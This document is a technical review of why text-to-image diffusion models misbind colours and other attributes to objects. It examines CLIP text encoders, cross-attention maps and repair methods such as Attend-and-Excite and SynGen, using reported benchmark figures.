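# Attribute binding failures in text-to-image models and what they show about combining conditions

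## How image models are conditioned, and what a binding failure is

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Attribute binding means applying each attribute in the prompt to the object it describes. For the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere", the model must make the cube red and the sphere blue, and a picture with the colours swapped is a binding failure. Models from 2022 got prompts this simple wrong more often than right. Current models mostly get them right but still make mistakes when a prompt is long or asks for something unusual.

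The picture can fail in several ways. In an omission, the sphere is missing, or both shapes are there but nothing is blue. In leakage, red spreads to the sphere or to the floor under it. In a swap, the cube is blue and the sphere is red, which amounts to leakage in both directions. Sometimes the two objects merge into a single rounded block with a bit of each colour.

Researchers use several names for these failures. *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2022) lists missing objects, attribute leakage and interchanged attributes. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes leakage onto another object in the prompt from leakage onto something the prompt never mentioned, as when "a spiky bowl and a green cat" produced a spiky plant. *InitNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024)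 calls merging "subject mixing", as when an apple and a pear came out as a combination of the two. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (Marioriyad, Soleymani Baghshah and colleagues, 2024) adds wrong positions and wrong counts, which are related errors but not binding failures.

Omission was the bigger problem in early models. Feng and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, then the leading open model, 500 prompts of the form "a red apple and a yellow banana". Annotators found both objects in 34.5% of the images, and both objects in the right colours in 19.2%. So about two in three images lacked at least one object, and more than two in five of the rest had a wrong colour.

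Models have improved a great deal since. In *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues had people re-score eight models on the 553 short prompts of *GenEval* (2023), a benchmark that covers objects, colours, counts and positions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 satisfied 42.5% of the prompts, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied 96.7% with a rewriting step that first expands the prompt. The remaining failures are more uneven. Qwen-Image scored 94.8% in the same study, yet *TexTailor* (2026) shows it failing on "A blue cloud and a white sky".

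The same problem may exist in language models. A condition is any piece of information that a generative model's output should match, such as a phrase in an image prompt or a tag on a document. A combined condition is two or more conditions that one output must satisfy together. Some researchers propose to steer text predictors (language models that continue or generate documents to match a given context) with tags for author, date and quality. A user could then request a combination that no training document had. The model might follow each tag when given it alone, but drop one or blend them when given all three. It is much harder to notice that the date tag on an essay had no effect than to spot a red sphere in an image. Image models are therefore a convenient place to study combined conditions, though how far the results carry over to language models remains to be argued.

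### From noise to picture

Most of the models discussed here are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. Training adds random noise to a real image and has the network predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and subtracts some of the predicted noise. Rassin and colleagues use 50 of these steps in their experiments. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed grid called a latent, and a decoder turns the final grid into pixels.

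The predicted noise has a second reading. The score of a noisy image *z* is the gradient of its log probability: the direction in which a small change raises the probability fastest. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the relation as

ε(z) ≈ −σ ∇ log p(z),

where ε is the network's prediction and σ the noise level. Subtracting predicted noise therefore moves the image towards more probable images. Given a prompt *c*, the network estimates the score of p(z | c) instead. Bayes' rule, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) applies it, splits that score into ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(c | z). The first term points towards plausible pictures in general and the second towards pictures that fit the prompt.

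A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word), and the image network receives these vectors instead of the words. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, without further training. FLUX, an open model family from 2024, combines a CLIP-based encoder with T5, a language model trained on text alone.

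Cross-attention then carries the vectors into the picture. Each patch of the latent produces a query, and each token supplies a key and a value. The attention map is

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where Q holds the queries, K the keys, and d is their dimension. For every patch this gives a set of weights over the tokens that add up to one, and the patch receives the average of the values under those weights. If a patch puts 0.7 on "sphere", 0.2 on "blue" and 0.1 on everything else, what it gets is mostly sphere with some blue. Collecting one token's weights over all patches gives a heat map of where that word acts. Feng and colleagues, building on earlier work, take the maps to govern layout and the values to govern content.

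This formula doesn't tie "blue" to "sphere", because each patch weighs each token separately. The pairing has to come either from the encoder, if its vector for "sphere" already carries some information about "blue", or from the attention maps, if those for "blue" and "sphere" happen to cover the same patches. Newer designs change the architecture, but the problem largely remains. FLUX processes text and image tokens together in joint attention layers (57 of them, according to *DreamRenderer*, 2025), and *DreamRenderer* still has to restrict which tokens may attend to which to keep attributes on their objects.

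Last comes classifier-free guidance, which nearly every text-to-image system uses to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. During training the prompt is blank for a random share of the examples, so one network learns to predict noise both with a condition and without. (Ho and Salimans found that 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% worse.) At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler uses

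ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z).

With w = 0 this is the plain conditional prediction. A larger w amplifies the difference the prompt makes, so the images match the condition more closely but vary less. Because *c* stands for the whole prompt, guidance provides no separate information for recovering the right pairing if the conditional prediction has the colours muddled.

### One joint model, or two models combined

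Let *a* be the phrase "a red cube" and *b* be "a blue sphere". An ordinary text-to-image model learns p(x | a, b), the distribution of images given both phrases, using a single network that receives the entire prompt. Whether it can correctly draw a combination that was not in its training data depends on how it generalises from the combinations that were.

The other approach is to combine p(x | a) and p(x | b) at sampling time. Composable Diffusion, a method that Feng and colleagues compared with their own, splits the prompt at the word "and", feeds each phrase to its own diffusion process, and adds the predictions.

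The two routes can give different pictures even when every network involved is perfect, because p(x | a) and p(x | b) do not determine p(x | a, b). If every red cube in a training set sits alone in the middle of the frame, and so does every blue sphere, the two separate distributions are easy to learn, but neither contains information about where the objects go when both are present. Adding the predictions may well put both in the middle. *Object-Conditioned Energy-Based Attention Map Alignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and Wu, 2024) reports that Composable Diffusion often blends objects. A failure on the first route is therefore evidence about what a network learned, but adding the predictions may be the entire cause of a failure on the second.

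### When a combination holds and when it collapses

A model that sometimes fails at each of two conditions will usually satisfy both together less often than either alone, even if combining them adds no difficulty. Suppose a model draws a red cube correctly 90% of the time and a blue sphere correctly 90% of the time. If the two successes are independent, both will be correct in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images. A combined condition *holds* if outputs satisfy all its parts at a rate near or above the product of the separate success rates, and *collapses* if the rate is far below that product. In this example, a joint rate of 79% would count as holding and 30% as collapsing. There is no sharp line between the two, and small samples make borderline cases harder to classify. With a hundred images, the standard error on 81% is about four percentage points.

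The parts have to be the bound phrases, each pairing a color with its object. An image with the colors swapped still contains red, blue, a cube and a sphere, so it would pass a checklist of those four words.

Correlated errors can raise or lower the joint success rate. If both objects fail in the same images, the joint rate rises to 90%. If the objects compete for space, so that one fails only where the other succeeds, it falls to 80%. The range is narrow when each object succeeds 90% of the time, but it widens quickly as the individual rates fall. At 50% each, independent errors would give a joint rate of 25%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

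These limits apply only when both separate rates come from images made with the full prompt. Rates measured on each part alone guarantee no such floor, and the two kinds of rate differ widely. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave language models up to ten compatible writing instructions at once and predicted how often a response would satisfy all of them. With ten instructions, the product of the rates measured alone was off by 0.34 on average, while the product of the rates measured with all ten present was off by 0.02. In their coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only instruction and 20% when it came with five others.

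The instructions were harder to follow when combined, and after accounting for that drop, the failures were close to independent. "Separate success rates" therefore has to mean rates measured with each condition alone. Rates from the joint prompt already include most of the drop, so a study that reports only those can show whether errors cluster but not whether performance collapsed when the conditions were combined.

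Averages also hide differences between pairs of instructions. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) calculated the joint rate minus the product for 231 pairs. Fifteen were contradictory, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. They report that about 12% of the other 216 fell significantly short of the product, but the upper end of their 95% interval is 11.6%, so "around a tenth" is safer. One satisfiable pair, exactly five bullet points plus a section on assumptions, never succeeded. Other pairs exceeded the product. For example, models met a demand for named sources more often alongside a required section, which gave them a place to put the citations.

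By this test, Stable Diffusion's 19.2% on two coloured objects looks like a collapse. It would be a hold only if the model drew a single coloured object correctly at most about 44% of the time (0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.19), which would be a poor score on a much easier task.

### Four places to lose a combined condition

A collapse has to happen somewhere between the prompt and the finished picture, and there are four candidates.

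Encoding is the earliest stage at which binding can fail. If the vectors for "a red cube and a blue sphere" hardly differ from those for "a blue cube and a red sphere", the image network has almost no information about which colour belongs to which shape. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) tested CLIP on prompts such as "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" and found that it could recognise the attributes but did no better than chance at binding them. The test used both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder, so it does not by itself show that the text encoder is at fault.

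Routing directs each word in the prompt to a region of the image. Zhang and colleagues tracked the attention maps for "a purple crown and a blue suitcase" under several methods. When the map for "crown" stayed weak during the first half of denoising, the crown was missing from the image. When both objects had strong maps but the map for "purple" did not line up with the one for "crown", the suitcase came out purple.

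The learned distribution can cause binding failures even when the encoder and attention maps work correctly. In most photographs the sky is blue and the clouds are white, so a network that has learned this pattern may reproduce it even when the prompt clearly asks for the reverse. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), which uses diffusion models to label images instead of generating them, traces part of their misbinding to such learned pairings of colour and object. Training support, meaning the conditions and combinations that the training data covers, also matters.

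The sampling rule turns the network's predictions into an image. It consists of the guidance weight, any formula for adding predictions, and the starting noise. Whether a prompt succeeds can depend on the starting noise. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced the internal features behind the blue in "a red apple and a blue cup" and found stray red features among them for three of five random seeds. Amplifying the red features turned the cup red.

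Guo and colleagues attribute binding failures to "invalid initial noise", but the fault seems to lie in the model. A network that had learned p(x | a, b) exactly, with an accurate sampler, would turn almost any initial noise into a correct image. If some initial noise fails, the model is giving non-negligible probability to wrong images, and choosing better noise works around that fault.

The same caution applies to fixes in general, since a fix in one place can make up for a loss in another. Rassin and colleagues suspect that the encoder loses the sentence's structure, but their fix doesn't change the encoder. They use a grammatical parser to identify which adjective belongs to which noun, then push the attention maps to match. The parser supplies the pairing from outside the model, so the fix would help whether the encoder had lost the pairing or the attention layers had failed to use it.

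## CLIP text encoders: when the prompt's structure is lost before drawing starts

Researchers suspected early on that CLIP's text encoder was losing the pairing of attributes and objects, because OpenAI had trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, a task that rarely depends on which adjective goes with which noun.

### Why matching captions teaches little about pairing

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its two networks turn pictures and captions into vectors of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and compares every picture with every caption. The aim, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes it, is a high similarity for the N true pairs and a low one for the other N² − N combinations. For picture *i* the loss is

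−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures.

Suppose one caption in the batch is "a red cube and a blue sphere", and the others describe a wedding, a road map and a dog on a beach. An encoder that recorded only the unordered set *red, cube, blue, sphere* could match the caption to its picture as easily as one that recorded which color goes with which shape. The pairing affects the loss only if the batch also contains a caption like "a blue cube and a red sphere", and web captions seldom come with such close variants. Researchers call a model that ignores the pairing a bag-of-words model.

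If this account is right, a training objective that treats phrases separately should help. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) added losses that match individual noun phrases, such as "black sweater", to the image, and binding improved in a CLIP-type model.

### A diffusion model used as a classifier

In 2023 Kevin Clark and Priyank Jaini of Google DeepMind measured how badly CLIP binds, in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, and compared it with two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Google's Imagen. CLIP can choose between two captions directly, by their similarity to the picture. A generator has no such output, so Clark and Jaini used its denoising error instead. They added noise to a picture, had the model reconstruct the picture under each candidate caption, and picked the caption that gave the smallest error:

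ŷ = argmin over *y* of E[ wₜ ‖x − x̃(xₜ, y, t)‖² ].

Here *x* is the picture, xₜ is the picture with noise of level *t*, x̃ is the reconstruction given caption *y*, and wₜ is a weight for the noise level. They averaged over many noise samples, using the same samples for every caption so that only the caption differed. The method is far too slow for a practical classifier, but it allows a direct comparison with CLIP on the same pictures.

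Each task had 1,000 examples, all computer renderings of two objects with different shapes. For a scene with a yellow sphere and a gray cube, a control task tested only whether a colour or shape was present. A pair task compared the full description with a version that swapped the attributes. A single-object task compared, for example, "a yellow sphere" with "a gray sphere". Guessing gives 50% on every task.

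| Task | CLIP | Stable Diffusion | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: colour | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| Control: shape | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| Pair: shape and colour | 54% | 85% | 100% |
| Single object: which colour | 53% | 59% | 73% |
| Single object: which shape | 52% | 65% | 66% |
| Pair: shape and size | 52% | 63% | 99% |
| Pair: shape and position | 50% | 49% | 74% |

CLIP scored between 48% and 54% on every binding task. The generators did better, though unevenly. With single-object captions, Imagen often chose the colour of the larger object, whatever its shape. Clark and Jaini suspect that at high noise levels, any caption that names the colour of a large region helps the reconstruction.

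Stable Diffusion's 85% in the table shows that CLIP's text vectors contain some information about the pairing, because Stable Diffusion relies on those vectors and could not otherwise have beaten 50%. CLIP compares pictures with one vector for the whole caption, while Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses a vector for every token, so the pairing could be present in the token vectors but missing from the caption vector. Choosing between two captions for a finished picture is also much easier than generating the picture, which is why the same model can score 85% here and still fail in most of the images that Feng and colleagues had it generate.

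Clark and Jaini give Imagen's text encoder, T5, part of the credit for its lead, citing two earlier results. Imagen's developers had tried CLIP's text encoder in place of T5 and got worse pictures for prompts about specific colours or positions. OpenAI had found that DALL-E 2, which uses a CLIP text encoder, bound attributes worse than its older model GLIDE, whose text network was trained together with the image generator. On this explanation, GLIDE's text network learned to keep whatever the generator needed, including which attribute belongs to which object, while CLIP's only had to tell captions apart. The Imagen test is better evidence, since DALL-E 2 and GLIDE differ in more than their text encoders.

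### How "green" gets into "a red apple"

CLIP's text encoder uses a causal mask, so each token receives information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In "a green bag and a red apple", the vector for "bag" can't contain anything about the apple, but the vectors for "red" and "apple" can contain information about "green".

Feng and colleagues showed this in a small case study. They first had Stable Diffusion draw "a red apple" and got an ordinary red apple. Then they encoded "a green bag and a red apple", took only the vectors for "a red apple", and used them to replace the original ones, keeping the starting noise the same. The new image had a large solid green region. The green could only have come from the vectors for "a red apple", since the image network received none for "a green bag". This makes the experiment clean, though it is a single example.

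Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, tested the same asymmetry on a larger scale. Among 220 generated images that contained both requested objects, the second object's attribute was missing or wrong much more often than the first's. They also found that all of CLIP's token vectors share a common average direction, and that the vectors of later words lie closer to it, even when the same nouns are compared in both positions. To test whether this affects the image, they slightly rotated the vectors of the requested objects and attributes. Rotating them towards the shared direction raised the omission rate from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Random rotations of the same size had almost no effect. Later words thus seem to be depicted less reliably because their vectors both carry traces of earlier words and are less distinctive.

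The mask makes leakage possible, but it can't be the whole cause. Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much each word contributes to the vector of each other word in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024). They used 780 prompts such as "a green bench and a red car". In the last layer of CLIP, the second object's vector received a larger contribution from the first object's colour than from its own in 65.7% of the prompts. For Llama 3, a language model that also has a causal mask, the figure was 1.5%. Over all layers the gap is smaller, 18.7% for CLIP against 8.1% for Llama 3. The difference in training is a more likely explanation than the mask, because Llama 3 learned by predicting the next word, and confusing the bench with the car leads to bad predictions.

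Misdirected attention inside CLIP also explains only a small part of the binding errors. When Zarei and colleagues manually overrode it in the last three layers, preventing "car" from attending to "green", their measure of correct colours improved by 2.93%.

### Repairs that change only the text vectors

A different experiment by Zarei and colleagues had a much larger effect. They froze Stable Diffusion 1.4's image network and, for each prompt, adjusted the text vectors directly until the network became good at denoising correct pictures of that prompt. They then generated new images from the adjusted vectors, and a vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 1 by answering questions about whether it matched its prompt. The average score rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colours, from 0.43 to 0.73 for textures and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shapes.

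So the image network can draw these combinations given suitable vectors. This does not show whether CLIP's own vectors lacked the pairing, because the adjustment used correct pictures of each prompt and could have added the missing information.

Their practical method allows a stronger conclusion. Instead of new vectors for every prompt, it learns one linear map and applies it to all prompts. The simple version transforms each token's vector cᵢ separately:

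cᵢ′ = Wᵀcᵢ + b.

The extended version, WiCLP, computes each new vector from the token and its two neighbours on either side. Zarei and colleagues trained *W* and *b* on generated images filtered for correctness and left CLIP and the image network unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the colour score rose from 0.38 to 0.48 with the simple map and to 0.54 with WiCLP. Retraining all of CLIP's text encoder gave 0.52. Human judges preferred the WiCLP images in 51.9% of votes and the unmodified model's in 34.6%, and the rest were ties.

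A fixed linear map cannot add information about a particular prompt, so any improvement must come from rearranging what CLIP's vectors already held. At least part of the pairing must therefore have reached the image network in a form that the network used badly. WiCLP takes neighbouring tokens as input, so it can recover the pairing from word order alone in a prompt like "a red book and a yellow vase", where every adjective stands next to its noun. The score rises when a colour moves to the right object, but also when a missing object appears, so a map that only made weak words stronger would raise it too.

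The remaining repairs deal with the end-of-text tokens that CLIP's encoder adds to fill every prompt up to 77 tokens. The causal mask lets only these tokens attend to the entire prompt, and the image network attends to them like any others. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, gave the model only the end-of-text vectors from "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat" and got images with most of the prompt's content. These vectors mix all the attributes together and aren't tied to any one object.

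Their remedy, end token substitution, encodes a second prompt without the attributes, here "a cat and a dog", and uses its end-of-text vectors in place of the originals. The words of the full prompt keep their vectors, so the hat and the sunglasses are still in the input, but only next to the animals wearing them. In one example, the substitution removed the dog's sunglasses from a boy who was meant to wear only a hat. Hu and colleagues do not score the substitution separately. Together with their other change to the vectors, which adds each object's vector to those of its attributes, it raised the colour score of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, from 0.64 to 0.66. Adding losses that adjust the vectors during the first steps of denoising, including one that concentrates each object's attention map, raised the score further, to 0.77.

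Substitution leaves the objects themselves mixed. When Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* on an edit that asked for "a red diamond and a golden apple", the apple came out with diamond-like decoration. Blanking the end-of-text vectors, or taking them from an empty prompt, badly damaged image quality, so the image network evidently relies on them. Mun and colleagues instead encode each object's phrase separately and restrict it to that object's region of the picture. This keeps one object from leaking into the other's vectors, but the pairing of attributes with objects now comes from splitting the prompt and marking out regions rather than from the encoder.

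### Whether the pairing survives in CLIP's vectors

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) ran the most direct test of what CLIP's vectors contain in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They first confirmed that CLIP has trouble matching captions to images when only the colour assignments differ. Given a rendered scene, its caption and the same caption with the colours swapped, CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 58% of the time across three datasets, where chance is 50%.

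They then tested text and pictures separately with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a frozen model's vector as input. Each probe predicted the colour of one object, such as the cube, from the single vector for a caption like "blue cylinder and red cube". The test captions used combinations of coloured objects that were absent from the probe's training data. The probes reached 100% accuracy on the text vectors and 96% on the picture vectors, compared with about 12% for guessing among the eight possible colours. For text, accuracy stayed above 80% with as many as ten objects.

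High probe accuracy can be misleading, because a probe may work out an answer that the model itself never represents in a usable way. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a new encoder only to list the colours present, with no reward for pairing them with objects. Probes on this encoder still reached 85% accuracy on text and 66% on pictures. Most of CLIP's 100% on text therefore does not require an encoder that learned binding, and only the gap between 85% and 100% is evidence that CLIP learned it.

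Their second experiment is more convincing. They multiplied CLIP's text vectors by a learned matrix before comparing them with the picture vectors, and changed nothing else. On the simplest dataset, accuracy at rejecting swapped captions rose from 58% to 95%, again on combinations absent from training. As with WiCLP, a matrix can't supply a pairing that the vectors lack, so the pairing was already in both the text and the picture vectors, but CLIP's training hadn't aligned them. The gains were smaller on captions of real photographs. Accuracy on one benchmark of swapped attributes and objects rose from 62% to 74%.

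The same experiments support the explanation based on CLIP's training objective. Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on ordinary photo captions, with and without shuffled versions of the captions as wrong answers. On a test of choosing the caption with the correct word order, unmodified CLIP scored 60%. Training with the shuffled captions raised the score to 84%, while training without them lowered it to 42%. The shuffled captions made little difference for rendered shapes, probably because with only three shapes and eight colours, a batch already contains many nearly identical captions.

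Well-chosen wrong answers in training may matter for new combinations too. Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, retrained CLIP on scenes of two coloured shapes using only correct labels. The model then had to pick the one true label, such as "green cylinder", from five options, two of which had the attributes swapped. It scored 76% on combinations from its training set and 23% on new ones, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. ViLT, which processes the picture and the words in one network, scored 99.9% and 83% after similar training.

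CLIP's failure at matching is therefore weaker evidence about image generators than it first appeared. Stable Diffusion never uses CLIP's image encoder, so a misalignment between images and text cannot affect it directly. It receives token vectors that contain the pairing along with traces of the wrong attributes, so "lost" is too strong a word in most cases. A network trained on better-matched vectors, or a linear map between the text encoder and the network, can often separate the red from the green in the vector for "red".

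### Language models as text encoders

Developers have largely stopped relying on CLIP alone. Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, combines CLIP encoders with T5, as FLUX does. In 2025 developers began using large general-purpose language models instead. Alibaba's Qwen-Image encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and FLUX.2 uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The smaller FLUX.2 klein models, released in January 2026, use Qwen3. Google and OpenAI publish few details about how their image models encode text.

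Better encoders probably account for some of the recent progress in binding, but it is hard to say how much, because image networks and training data improved at the same time. The colour scores that Zarei and colleagues report, before and after adding their linear map, show how loosely the encoder and the result are connected:

| Model | Text encoder | Colour score | With linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
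| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP and T5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

For the last three models, the map's training images came from newer and better generators. PixArt-α uses T5, which mixes up attributes less than CLIP does, yet it scores well below SDXL, which uses only CLIP. It also gains about as much from the map as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does. For DeepFloyd, which also uses T5, adjusting the vectors for "a red book and a yellow vase" raised the score from 0.44 to 0.91. Evidently, an image network can make poor use of text vectors even when they come from a language model.

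## Stable Diffusion: attention maps that miss or mix objects

Good text vectors help only if the image network applies each one in the right place. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention determines where each word acts. From late 2022, researchers tried to repair binding by intervening in cross-attention without changing the network's weights. Most of them used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, so their reported error rates are for early models.

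### Reading an attention map

The attention map M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) gives each patch weights over the tokens that add up to one, so a patch with a weight of 0.8 on "dog" has at most 0.2 left for "suitcase". A word's weights across patches don't have to add up to any fixed total, so a word can have low weights everywhere. In the formulas for the remedies, Aₛ is the map of word *s*, and Aₛ[i] is its weight at patch *i*.

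A published heat map is a processed average of many attention maps. The network has many attention layers, each with several heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), and computes new maps at every denoising step. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) averages the maps that use a 16 × 16 grid of patches. It also discards the start-of-text token, which receives a large share of the attention in every image, and rescales the rest.

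Chefer and colleagues report that if a noun's attention stays too low in the early steps, the object never appears in the image. In one of their examples, Stable Diffusion drew a cat but no frog. The attention map for "cat" covered the cat, while the map for "frog" highlighted unrelated regions.

Attributes tend to leak from one object to another when the words' attention maps overlap. Rassin and colleagues show the maps for "a red crown and a golden strawberry" step by step. At the start, the maps for all four words cover much the same patches. If the map for "golden" still overlaps with the map for "crown" when the objects take shape, the crown is likely to turn golden.

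These patterns don't establish what causes what. The queries come from the noisy image, so if no frog is forming, no patch will have a query that matches "frog", and the word's map will be weak. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that attention patterns count as causal evidence only when someone changes a component and observes the effect. The remedies below are interventions of this kind, although some change much more than the attention.

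### StructureDiffusion: encoding each phrase separately

When CLIP encodes the prompt "a purple dog and a yellow suitcase", its vector for "suitcase" contains some information about "purple". StructureDiffusion, a method by Feng and colleagues, tries to remove this information. A parser extracts the noun phrases, and CLIP encodes "a purple dog" and "a yellow suitcase" separately. For each phrase, the method copies the full prompt's vectors and replaces the ones for that phrase's words with the separately encoded ones.

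At each cross-attention layer, the network computes the attention map M once, from the full prompt. It applies that map to every version of the values and averages the results:

O = (1 / (k + 1)) Σᵢ M Vᵢ,

where *k* is the number of phrases and the sum includes the original prompt. The average explains why the effect is mild. With two phrases there are three versions of the vector for "suitcase", and only the one from "a yellow suitcase" is free of "purple".

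Feng and colleagues tested the method on ABC-6K, a set of 6,400 captions with at least two colour words each. Half describe real photographs, and the other half are the same captions with the colours switched. The researchers removed the fifth of image pairs that looked most alike, then had annotators compare 1,500 pairs. The annotators judged StructureDiffusion's image closer to the prompt in 42.2% of cases and Stable Diffusion's in 35.6%. Only 14.1% of the wins were for better-matched colours.

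On the StructureDiffusion paper's 500 prompts with two coloured objects, the method raised the share of images with both objects from 34.5% to 38.0%, and the share with both in the right colours from 19.2% to 22.7%. Among images that contained both objects, the share with the right colours rose from 56% to 60%. The share of images in which GLIP, an automatic object detector, detected both objects barely rose, but GLIP's results differed from the annotators' on more than half of all images.

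In one example from Feng and colleagues, the prompt describes a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles. StructureDiffusion removed the yellow from the tiles but left the attention maps nearly unchanged, and the map for "yellow" still covered some of the floor. Feng and colleagues conclude that misplaced attention contributes little to leakage. The example shows that colour can leak through the content of the text vectors even when the maps stay the same, but it is a single image. They also found that a missing sheep appeared when they computed a separate map for each phrase, so the maps do seem to matter for omission.

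### Attend-and-Excite: strengthening the weakest noun

Attend-and-Excite changes the noisy image instead of the text vectors. For "a purple dog and a yellow suitcase", one denoising step goes as follows:

1. The network runs on the current noisy latent *z*, and the method collects the maps for "dog" and "suitcase".
2. It blurs each map slightly and takes the highest value. Suppose this is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "suitcase".
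3. It computes the loss, L = maxₛ (1 − max Aₛ), where *s* runs over the nouns. The two terms are 0.3 and 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 and depends only on "suitcase".
4. It changes the latent to reduce the loss: z′ = z − α ∇L, where α is the step size.
5. The network runs again on z′ and removes noise as usual.

If "dog" has the lower peak at the next step, the update strengthens "dog" instead. The method makes these updates in the first 25 of 50 steps, because later steps no longer move objects. It repeats the update until the weakest noun's peak reaches 0.05 at the start, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. Too many updates at once would push the latent away from the latents the network was trained on and make the image incoherent.

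The blurring in step 2 is needed because high attention at one point is not enough to produce the object. Without it, a single patch can reach a high value for "dog" when the image contains only something like the outline of a leg.

The loss doesn't include the words "purple" or "yellow". Chefer and colleagues still expected colours to improve, because the encoder has already mixed "yellow" into the vector for "suitcase", so strengthening attention to "suitcase" should also strengthen some of the yellow.

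Attend-and-Excite evaluated its method on 276 prompts built from 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colours, with 64 images per prompt. In a user study, 65 people saw 30 of the prompts with four images from each of four methods and chose the set that best matched the prompt. Attend-and-Excite received 90.7% of the votes for two animals, 77.6% for an animal and a coloured object, and 77.2% for two coloured objects. Stable Diffusion received between 2% and 14%. These percentages measure relative preference, so they don't show how many images were correct.

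### SynGen: matching modifiers to their nouns

SynGen, the method of Rassin and colleagues, updates the latent in the same way and also stops after 25 of 50 steps, but its loss concerns pairs of words. A parser groups "purple" with "dog" and "yellow" with "suitcase". The loss is

L = Σ dist(Aₘ, Aₙ) − Σᵢ (1 / |Uᵢ|) Σ ½ [dist(Aₘ, Aᵤ) + dist(Aᵤ, Aₙ)].

In both parts, *m* is a modifier and *n* is its noun. The first sum makes their maps overlap. The second runs over each group *i* and each word *u* in Uᵢ, the set of words outside that group, and pushes those words' maps away from the group's maps. The method rescales each map to add up to one, then computes the distance between maps as a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

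Suppose the dog is forming in the left half of the picture and the suitcase in the right. The map for "dog" has 90% of its weight on the left, and the map for "suitcase" has 90% on the right. If the map for "purple" has 40% on the left and 60% on the right, its distance is 0.65 from "dog" and 0.27 from "suitcase", so the suitcase is likely to come out purple. An update that puts 80% of the weight for "purple" on the left changes its distance to 0.04 from "dog" and 1.25 from "suitcase", and both changes lower the loss.

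Three crowd workers judged the images for each prompt, and the majority decided the result. Workers could call all the methods equally good or equally bad. On 177 prompts from the Attend-and-Excite set, SynGen won 38.4%, Attend-and-Excite 18.1% and Stable Diffusion 1.7%, and no method won on 37.3%. SynGen also led on 600 prompts with less common modifiers and on 600 ABC-6K captions, where it won 28.0% against 11.2% for Attend-and-Excite.

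Rassin and colleagues then had people count individual errors. The counts for the 177 prompts are more informative than the votes:

| Method | Attributes on the right object | Attributes on a wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 59.1% | 68.6% | 20.6% |
| StructureDiffusion | 55.7% | 67.6% | 21.1% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 81.9% | 63.8% | 1.4% |
| SynGen | 94.8% | 23.8% | 2.8% |

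An attribute can count in both of the first two columns, for example when the suitcase is yellow but the dog is yellow too. With Attend-and-Excite, almost every object appeared and most had the right colour, but colours leaked onto other objects nearly as often as before. SynGen removed most of the leakage. The gains were smaller on 200 ABC-6K captions, which describe fuller scenes. SynGen put 63.7% of attributes on the right object, up from 52.7% for Stable Diffusion, and the share of missing objects hardly changed.

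### What each loss leaves unfixed

Each loss leaves out something the other measures. Attend-and-Excite's loss contains no modifiers, so it has the same value whether "purple" covers the dog or the suitcase. Rescaling removes a map's overall strength from SynGen's loss, so the loss would be the same if the map for "dog" were ten times weaker at every patch.

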